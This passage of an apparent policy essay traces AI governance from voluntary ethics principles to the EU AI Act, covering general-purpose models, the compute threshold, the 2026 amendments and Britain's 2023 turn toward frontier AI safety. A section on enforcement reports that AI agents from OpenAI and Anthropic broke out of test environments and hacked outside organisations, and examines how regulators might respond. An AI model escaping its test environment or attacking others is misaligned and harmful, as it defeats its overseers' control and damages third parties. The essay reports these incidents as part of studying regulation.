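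This evidence is indirect, because nobody had compared companies that adopted AI principles with similar companies that did not, and in 2019 most of the principles were too new for such a study. The comparison with medicine also offers some hope, since medical codes were once fairly bare statements of good conduct too and became more demanding over time. But Mittelstadt expected the conflict between ethics and commercial interests to persist, and he noted that employees who put the public before their company often suffer serious personal consequences. Eighteen months later, many people saw Gebru's departure as an example of this.

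Supporters of principles could address some of these problems with more detailed guidance. The expert group turned its seven requirements into a checklist, tested it with more than 350 organisations and published a final version in July 2020. A checklist helps developers who want to do the right thing but don't know how, although it gives no new incentive to those who find doing so too expensive.

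### Ethics washing

Critics used the term "ethics washing" for adopting principles to look responsible and avoid regulation. Mittelstadt found the charge hard to dismiss. Signing a vague code costs a company nothing, improves its reputation and gives policymakers a reason not to pass new laws. In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, publicly called its guidelines ethics washing. He complained that the group had given up its "red lines", a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

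The timing partly supports the critics. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider legislation on robotics and AI. Industry warned that regulation would stifle innovation, and the Commission chose voluntary guidelines. That choice may have delayed legislation by a year or two.

A counterargument is that the principles helped prepare for a law. In June 2019, two months after publishing its guidelines, the EU's expert group recommended new legal safeguards, even though industry supplied about half its members. It wanted a risk-based approach, with precaution where a use posed "unacceptable" risks, and asked for its guidelines to become compulsory in the public sector. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also used the principles in legal work. Ienca and Vayena (2020) mapped them for its committee on AI while it was considering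 a treaty.

Mittelstadt himself allowed that the approach could count as a success if a binding framework with clear duties to the people affected emerged from AI ethics. Both sides may therefore be partly right. Some companies probably did hope that principles would delay legislation, and the same principles later saved the people drafting it a good deal of work. Nobody knows whether the delay was worth it, because nobody knows what the Commission would have proposed in 2018 without the guidelines.

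### From seven requirements to a bill

Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone will ever know whether the expert group's recommendations prompted von der Leyen's promise a few weeks later. In the multiple streams model, the recommendations provided a solution, and her arrival was the political change. As a new president, she needed a programme and was not bound by her predecessor's reluctance.

The Commission published a White Paper, or policy plan, in February 2020. It divided AI systems into high-risk ones, which would be subject to new obligations, and all others. It left out the expert group's category of unacceptable risk. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the consultation, and a large majority agreed that existing law had gaps or that Europe needed new legislation.

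According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, officials then compared options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme, which would have kept much of the ethics approach, to compulsory requirements for every AI system. They chose compulsory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for others. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected their first assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021. The proposal, published on 21 April 2021, included a short list of prohibited practices, which brought back something like Metzinger's red lines.

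The European Commission described the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from" the expert group's guidelines. Most of the seven requirements in those guidelines reappear, but some in much reduced form.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What became of it in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Compulsory human oversight, but no assessment of effects on fundamental rights |
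| Technical robustness and safety | Compulsory robustness, accuracy and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Compulsory rules on data quality, with privacy left mainly to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Compulsory information for the organisations using a system, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No separate requirement, but rules on data and testing meant to reduce discrimination |
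| Societal and environmental well-being | No compulsory requirement, though companies could cover it in voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Compulsory documentation, record-keeping and checks before sale, but no new right of redress for people harmed |

The requirements that survived best were those an engineer could document and an inspector could check. The Commission had modelled the proposal on European product safety law, which covers products such as toys and medical devices, and environmental well-being is difficult to check from a manufacturer's paperwork. Smuha and Yeung object that this model gave companies duties but gave no rights to the people they use AI on. For example, a job applicant rejected by hiring software would benefit if the company had tested it properly, but could not demand compensation under the proposed law.

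In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the Commission cited the "plethora" of existing codes as evidence that its requirements reflected a widely shared approach, and noted that many careful companies already met them. It did not say that voluntary ethics had failed. Officials in Brussels presented the new law as the next step in what they had already been doing, whereas the monetarists in Hall's account of Britain won by attacking Keynesian policy. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, likewise describe the proposal as building on earlier initiatives that had foreshadowed legislation.

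Even so, officials had concluded that existing law was too weak. They noted that authorities often could not tell how an AI system had reached a decision, because nobody had to keep the records. They also thought that the law came into play too late, after a harmful system was already on the market. Both are reasons to think that good intentions need enforcement, which is close to Mittelstadt's view, although officials did not present them as a judgment on ethics principles.

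### The single market and global competition

The Commission may have proposed its AI law mainly to protect the single market, and anomalies may have had little influence. The proposal's first paragraph, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, gives the law's purpose as improving how the internal market works. Some member states were considering their own rules on AI, so a company selling software across Europe might have had to follow different rules in each country.

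This statement of purpose is weaker evidence of what officials cared about than it looks. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and its power to harmonise national rules for the sake of the market is one of its broadest. Officials who cared only about fundamental rights would have had good reason to justify the law in almost the same words. Smuha and Yeung read the White Paper as a light-touch plan for a competitive market, with rights and democracy as secondary concerns. They wanted a much stronger law, so they were inclined to notice what the Commission left out. But the Commission's choice of the product safety model fits their reading, and the law's design is stronger evidence than its stated purpose.

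The threat to the market explains well why the rules were European and binding, since a voluntary label could not have stopped a national parliament from adding its own requirements. It explains less clearly why national governments wanted rules in the first place. Some of them had presumably begun to doubt that companies would regulate themselves, in which case the loss of confidence in voluntary ethics came first and led to the threat to the market. But the examples in the Commission's White Paper included a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme, which were both voluntary, and competing labels can divide a market too.

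Global competition explains less about why the Commission changed its mind between 2018 and 2020. The Commission believed that Europe was behind the United States and China in AI, and hoped to make a selling point of "European values". It could also expect to influence rules elsewhere by legislating first. But it had the same rivals and the same selling point in 2018, when it used them to argue for voluntary guidelines, so competition alone cannot explain the change.

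### American policy documents

If scandals turned governments against voluntary ethics, the effect should have been visible in Washington, since Google and Facebook are American companies. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied 63 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had collected as its key strategic texts. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions and events it mentioned.

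Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events in these documents concerned matters such as technical advances, industrial adoption and competition with other countries. Only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned even one protest, scandal or disaster. Schiff also counted indicators, which are statistics and other measures that people use to show that a problem exists, and 84 per cent of them were economic, geopolitical or technical. He was somewhat surprised, because the press had heavily covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes.

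Of the 63 documents these officials wrote, 57 discussed ethics and 59 discussed innovation, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Ethics often appeared in the introduction but got less attention in the recommendations. Officials also tended to value ethics as a means to something else. The Department of Commerce, for instance, worried that people who suspected an AI system of bias might be slower to adopt it. An official who thinks this way will want the public to trust AI, and may be satisfied with principles that achieve that trust. There were exceptions, and some of the most serious discussions of ethics came from the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

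Schiff labelled all the paragraphs himself, so nobody checked whether another reader would have sorted them differently. Almost all the documents came from the executive branch, so a scandal could have changed the minds of voters or members of Congress without leaving much trace in the documents, as the letter about Gebru suggests. His broad definition of a focusing event also included AI victories at games, which probably lowered the share of scandals. Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to explain fully. American officials had many chances to cite the scandals as a reason to stop relying on voluntary principles, but they rarely did. Schiff concluded that they were layering ethics onto an older policy of promoting innovation.

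### The five questions in 2018 and 2021

The clearest change in Europe was in the policy instruments. In 2018 the Commission relied on voluntary guidelines for AI, alongside general laws such as the GDPR. In 2021 it proposed bans, legal duties and inspections. Because these instruments were new, so were their settings, including the list of high-risk uses.

Its idea of the problem changed less. Officials still worried that AI might harm people and that the public would not trust it. They had come to think that the danger depended on how people used a system, and that companies' promises were not enough for the riskiest uses. But the expert group had written most of this down by June 2019, when the ethics approach was at its height.

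The ranking of goals does not appear to have changed. Both the 2018 strategy and the 2021 proposal aimed to increase the use of AI in Europe while protecting European values. The guidelines already included safety and fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, the final Act still recalls the guidelines' seven principles and describes them as non-binding. On Hall's definition, then, the move from principles to the proposed law was a second-order change. The Commission had also relied on voluntary guidelines as its main AI policy for only about a year before von der Leyen promised a law, which was hardly long enough for a paradigm to become established.

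The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act changed who would have authority over AI more than it changed the goals. In 2019 the Commission had looked to an expert group to define trustworthy AI. Under the proposal, lawmakers would set the requirements, standards bodies would fill in the technical details, and national regulators would enforce them. Companies would keep an important role because the providers of many high-risk systems would assess their own compliance, but regulators could check those assessments.

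## How general-purpose models strained the EU's risk-based law

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it assumed that every AI system had a purpose that the company selling it could state. This was true of most AI on the market, but not of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, which could summarise a contract, write computer code or draft a love letter. The effort to fit such models into the law is the clearest case of stretching in AI policy. Lawmakers tried several approaches over the next five years, and officials in Brussels were still working on it in December 2026.

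### Sorting systems by intended purpose

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers presented it as a cure for over-regulation. Regulators would concentrate on the activities that could do the most harm and leave the rest alone. Under EU rules on meat, for example, inspectors who find signs of a risk to public health, such as salmonella, examine the animal further.

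The Commission used an AI system's intended purpose as a proxy for its risk. Officials could find this purpose in the instructions, advertising and technical documents from the system's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. If the purpose was on the banned list, the provider could not sell the system. A system was high-risk if it was a safety part of a product such as a medical device, or if its purpose fell into one of eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems had to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight before selling them. Most other systems carried few or no new duties.

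In its summary of the proposal, the European Parliament described the definition of AI as "future-proof". National governments were rewriting it within eight months.

Suppose a recruitment firm buys access to a general language model and uses it to rank job applicants. This is a high-risk use, but the developer did not intend the model for any particular use. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that changed a system's intended purpose took over the provider's duties, so the recruitment firm would have to vouch for training data it had never seen. Lawmakers could put the duties on the developer instead, but it would then have to manage the risks of every listed high-risk use, from marking exams to checking asylum claims, for customers it did not know.

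Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose system is by definition not limited to a specific purpose that could place it in a risk category. They also describe dangers that have little to do with the law's listed uses, such as criminals using a model to write phishing messages or ransomware, whatever its developer intended.

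Fry's criticism is more basic. A regulator who sorts activities by risk has to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and Fry argues that nobody can calculate either for some AI technologies. Inspectors can test a carcass for salmonella, but they have no similar test for an ability that nobody has yet discovered in a model. This criticism applies to any law that ranks AI by risk, including one that ranks models by what they can do.

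### The Council's first two repairs

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union, noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, circulated a compromise text, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). A new article stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and that selling or using one would not trigger any of its requirements.

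The law sorted systems by purpose and these systems had none, so logically it did not apply to them. But this dealt with the anomaly by leaving some of the most capable AI in the world unregulated. The same text also excluded systems used only for research and development, which looked like a minor clarification in 2021 but became the centre of a legal dispute in 2026.

France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed ending the exemption for general-purpose systems, and ministers agreed a common position that did so on 6 December 2022. Under that position, if a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A provider could avoid this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

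The Council had kept the idea of purpose but widened it from the use a provider intends to any use a customer might find. Almost any language model can rank job applicants, so the new rule covered nearly all of them, but nearly any provider could exempt its model with a sentence in the manual. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before, but by the end intended purpose did little to determine which models the rule covered.

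OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers met. National ambassadors had settled the text earlier in November, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. Officials had found this anomaly by working through a draft line by line.

### Parliament's rules and the objections to them

ChatGPT made it much harder to leave the problem to a later technical decision. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and report that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could still respond.

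On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a text with a separate category for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to look for foreseeable risks and test and document their models, regardless of the final application. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, who described the aim as covering the whole "value chain". For instance, if a language model was biased against speakers of some languages, its developer could correct the bias early, so the companies that built products on the model would not each have to discover it themselves.

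Parliament had accepted that a model could need regulating before anyone knew what it was for, which went beyond stretching the old idea of regulating AI by its use. The developer would answer for the model itself, and the recruitment firm would answer for how it used the model.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because they thought the risks lay in how it was applied. They proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, at first without penalties. Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain among the countries that challenged Parliament's approach, although Spain was chairing the Council and had to negotiate on its behalf.

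This was probably the clearest defence of the use-based approach in the whole negotiation. It also suited French and German industry, since Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building large models. The three governments still had a serious argument, because detailed rules about a technology can go out of date quickly, while rules about hiring or policing should outlast any particular model. But their remedy was odd, because they defended a binding, risk-based law by proposing the voluntary codes that the Commission had judged inadequate for high-risk systems in 2021.

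Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The negotiators had replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and split the duties into two levels. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the duties at each level. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

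### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Lawmakers then needed a way to decide which models posed systemic risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that a model qualifies if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it does. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, to train it. The developer then has to argue otherwise.

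Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, a computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

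Caputo puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would then need

$$6 \times (100 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would need

$$6 \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, well above it. With this much text, the dividing line falls at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer added another 1.7 trillion tokens of text, and nobody supposes that a model turns dangerous somewhere in the last tenth of its reading.

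This threshold had practical advantages, though any threshold is arbitrary at the margin. A company can work out the number before it starts training, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Caputo explains that the choice drew on "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as developers add data and computing power. The size of a training run therefore gave a rough forecast of what the model could do. Very large runs were also so expensive that regulators had only a few companies to watch.

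### What the threshold misses

Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable. One is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16, roughly a hundred times as many. The extra computation may let it solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. But this computation happens after training, so the training total is still 9 × 10^24 operations and the model is still below the threshold.

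Counting this extra computation would not help much, because a million of these long answers would take about 10^22 operations, or around 0.1 per cent of what it took to train the model. Total computation has become a poorer guide to what the model can do.

Developers also train models to reason, and that computation counts towards the threshold, so the measure captures some of the gain. But Caputo thinks it may still miss the real source of a model's capabilities unless the Act's phrase about "cumulative" training compute is "stretched quite far".

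A related problem is that more efficient designs can keep capable models below the threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same rule of thumb, a third of the threshold. The following month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's best reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests.

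The newest models from the largest American companies probably exceed the threshold many times over, so the gap matters mainly for cheaper competitors. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, but its staff have to notice the model first. Caputo predicted that the number would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission's AI Office has few staff and they can use a fixed number to decide which models to examine. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

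Caputo also asked whether an older and weaker model such as GPT-2 or GPT-3 was "general-purpose". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 gave a second compute figure, 10^23 operations, as a rough guide. Changing either number would be a first-order change. Finding a better measure than compute would be harder. France, Germany and Italy could fairly cite the reliance on compute as an example of a rule about technology that became outdated, but their own approach had no way to identify these models.

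### How talk of AI risk changed after ChatGPT

A new chapter in a law does not prove that people have changed their view of the problem. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in EU policy documents and media articles. They used software to look for patterns across large amounts of text (natural language processing) and also interpreted the texts themselves (qualitative content analysis). They organised the study around the introduction of the AI Act and the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT's release.

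They found an emphasis on four subjects: cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and risks that occur at scale. Cybersecurity and risks at scale fit a concern with models, because a general-purpose model can help with cyberattacks whatever it was built for, and one flaw in it can reach every product that other companies build on it. The worry about computing resources is closer to Europe's old fear of falling behind the United States and China. The interest in AI literacy leaves much of the solution to the people who use AI. This evidence suggests that the European discussion of risk broadened after ChatGPT without dropping its older concerns.

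Lawmakers were already negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared, so it is difficult to say which of the two changed the discussion. A subject can also be prominent in documents and newspapers without being a priority when officials have to choose. For example, the 2024 Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Two years later, lawmakers decided that this was too great a burden, especially for small firms, and now require companies only to take measures to support AI literacy.

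### The Digital Omnibus

That change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that also postponed the duties on high-risk systems. According to White & Case, the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once the technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Under the Commission's version, slow work by the standards bodies could have held up the duties without anybody deciding to delay them, whereas a further delay now needs another law that somebody has to defend in public.

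The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats intended purpose in two contradictory ways. Its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) narrow the definition of a safety component, which gives the provider's intentions more weight than before. AI inside a product now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a danger to health, safety or property, and not if the provider intends it only for convenience or efficiency.

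The ban on "nudification" apps covers systems that a provider intends for making fake intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. The maker of a general image generator can therefore break the law without intending this use. Here lawmakers looked at what a system can do and how well its provider controls it, as they had with the most capable models, but they put this test in the list of banned practices, the strictest part of the use-based scheme.

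The Omnibus also changed the order in which parts of the Act took effect. Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties would begin on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but kept the enforcement date for general-purpose models. The EU is now enforcing a chapter that was not in the 2021 proposal, while most of the duties at the centre of that proposal will not apply until December 2027 or later.

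The rules for models came first because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas a code of practice for general-purpose models was ready in 2025. The EU did not deliberately choose models over uses, but the timing could still have lasting effects. The AI Office is hiring its specialists and settling its routines around dangerous capabilities, and it will have had well over a year's practice before the main high-risk duties begin.

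### Enforcement and the research exemption

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used these powers that month to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

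The first real test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations in 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

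It is unclear whether the Act applies to the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exemption grew out of the narrower research exclusion of November 2021. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

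The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It has acted on this reading at least once. Officials acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act about an earlier escape in May. OpenAI would probably not have owed them a report if tests were wholly exempt. Stanciuc describes a similar argument from people familiar with the planned investigations, who said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

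The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, and neither company had intended its agent to attack those organisations. The concept of intended purpose, which did not work for classifying general-purpose models in 2021, could now help to decide whether developers are responsible for what their models do in tests.

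The exemption may also fail to protect some of the researchers it was meant for. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face could be liable under the Act, despite its commitment not to interfere with science. If that is right, and the lawyers cited by Constantin are right that the exemption covers testing, a university that shares a small model could have legal duties while a company testing the world's most capable model internally had none. This makes some sense for a law about products, because sharing a model resembles putting it on the market, but the duties would probably fall on the less dangerous activity.

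Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission seems to be stretching the law, since it is applying a product law to something that happened before there was a product. Her statement is weak evidence of what officials privately believe, because a regulator preparing a case can hardly announce that it may lack the power to bring one.

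Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest powers, to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, would have little effect on a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested restricting a model's access to the internet until its developer had fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them quickly.

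### A second-order change

Gstrein and colleagues argue that the Act marks a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance. This is a fair description, but it applies to the whole law, not specifically to the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter, yet the Commission already wanted companies to check high-risk systems before selling them.

There is a better case for calling the chapter a second paradigm inside the same law, because four of the five questions from Hall's theory have different answers there. The problem it addresses is what a model can do, whatever its use. The instruments include evaluations for dangerous capabilities and reports of serious incidents. The main setting is an amount of computation. Authority lies with the AI Office in Brussels, whereas national regulators supervise most high-risk systems.

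The ranking of goals did not change. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the European market, through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Most of that list would have been familiar to the officials who wrote the 2021 proposal. The recitals mention biological weapons and loss of control over a model, but nothing in the Act ranks catastrophes above discrimination or unsafe products. The chapter on general-purpose models is therefore a second-order change, though an unusually deep one because lawmakers' understanding of the problem also changed.

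The EU borrowed instruments from a rival approach but kept its own priorities, as the British Labour government did when it adopted monetary targets in 1976. A fine for an accident inside a laboratory would show that the Commission no longer treated the AI Act as purely a law about products, but would not by itself show that preventing catastrophes had become the EU's top priority for AI.

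## How authority over AI risk moved after ChatGPT

Peter Hall's account of paradigm shifts implies that a government will start to believe different people before it changes its approach to AI. Several governments did so in 2023. Britain is the best case to study because its ministers changed most of their AI advisers in about six months and published documents before, during and after the change.

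### Who advised governments before 2023

Before ChatGPT, most outside advisers to governments on AI worried about software that makes decisions about people. Boine calls this outlook the algorithmic accountability paradigm in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*. In this paradigm, the typical AI system ranks job applicants or predicts which defendants will reoffend, and the typical harms are discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain. Lawyers, ethicists and civil society groups know a lot about these harms.

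Boine contrasts them with the AI safety community, a network of researchers and advocates who thought companies might build AI as capable as people at every mental task and feared it could threaten humanity's survival. When ChatGPT appeared, no one had much evidence of the harm it might do, but the safety community had followed OpenAI and its rivals for years and could at least explain what they were trying to build. European lawmakers needed advice quickly, and Boine traces the AI Act's compute threshold to the people they consulted, who believed in scaling laws.

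Britain had two main advisory bodies. The AI Council, set up in 2019, advised on skills, data ethics, defence and regulation. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, created in 2018, had a board of eight outside experts and dealt with matters such as using algorithms to predict welfare fraud. Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of the AI developer DeepMind, sat on the AI Council, but she was one of many members, and the council's agenda covered the whole economy.

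### An open letter and a single sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. No leading developer stopped. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and member of the AI Council, later suggested that Musk wanted a pause because he was starting his own AI company, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). That may be true of Musk, but most of the thousands of other signatories had no such company.

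On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Officials who had worried in private could now say so without looking eccentric. The statement was partly meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, according to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*.

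Three chief executives could sign the statement probably because it made no specific request, unlike the letter, which had asked companies to do something expensive. Their signatures made the statement much more useful to politicians than the letter had been, because a minister who dismissed the danger now had to explain why he knew better than the people building the technology. The British government was already interested by then. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the same three chief executives in Downing Street six days before the statement.

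### Britain from March to November 2023

The UK government had set out its policy on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, with no new law at first. The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since a chatbot that summarises an article is much less risky than one that gives medical advice. It thought specific action on foundation models would be "premature", and that placing too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation.

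The white paper did discuss extreme risks. It proposed a risk-monitoring team that would watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, such as existential risks from AI as capable as people. It also raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. So officials already knew some of the safety community's main ideas in March but saw no urgent need to act on them. Even a safety organisation, the London think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wrote in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) that the white paper showed "real promise", though it also noted how much had happened since March.

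The white paper mentioned a new £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to build British capability and make sure the country benefited from the technology. In June Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written in the *Financial Times* magazine that the world must slow the race to "God-like AI", took charge. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the original aim had been to help Britain adopt safe AI, and that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. The government gave an existing body a different job, which is better evidence that it changed its mind than creating a new body would have been, because a government can add a new body without changing its existing priorities.

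The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published a progress report the same day, and the names in it show who had gained authority. Its advisory board had seven members. Two were AI researchers, Bengio and former OpenAI employee Paul Christiano. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were a doctor and an investor. Nobody was there as an ethicist or a lawyer. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, the department had one researcher with frontier AI experience, who had three years of it, and that eleven weeks later his team had more than fifty years combined. Some had come from DeepMind and Microsoft, others from safety groups such as Redwood Research. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a little over three months earlier, became a taskforce partner.

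The old advisers were leaving at the same time. In late April 2023 a minister thanked the AI Council for its help with the white paper. Ten weeks later, ministers announced that its members' terms were ending and that a wider pool of experts would take over, according to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation then lost its board, whose web page closed on 9 September, two days after the taskforce named its own board, according to The Next Web's *UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector* (2023). Officials again said that the members had served fixed terms. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure (*British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*). The official explanation may be accurate, but ministers could have appointed new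 members and chose not to.

Sunak explained the new policy on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were warning of the risks. He quoted the extinction statement, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. He thought companies should not be "marking their own homework", and announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for the government. But he would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

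A week later, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to co-operate on research and testing but accepted no binding duties.

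The United States announced its own safety institute during the summit. By the time the British institute launched, it had agreed to work with the American one and with Singapore's government, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The pool of trusted experts was small, and in April 2024 Christiano, from the British taskforce's board, became head of AI safety at the American institute.

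| | Britain in March 2023 | Britain in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **What is the problem?** | Some uses of AI are risky, and unclear rules put businesses and the public off | The same, and the most capable models might help people make weapons or escape control |
| **Which goals rank first?** | Innovation and public trust | Innovation still, with protection from extreme risks much higher than before |
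| **Which instruments?** | Non-binding principles for existing regulators | The same, plus government testing of models and international summits |
| **How are they set?** | No new law at first | No new law, with testing that depends on companies' consent |
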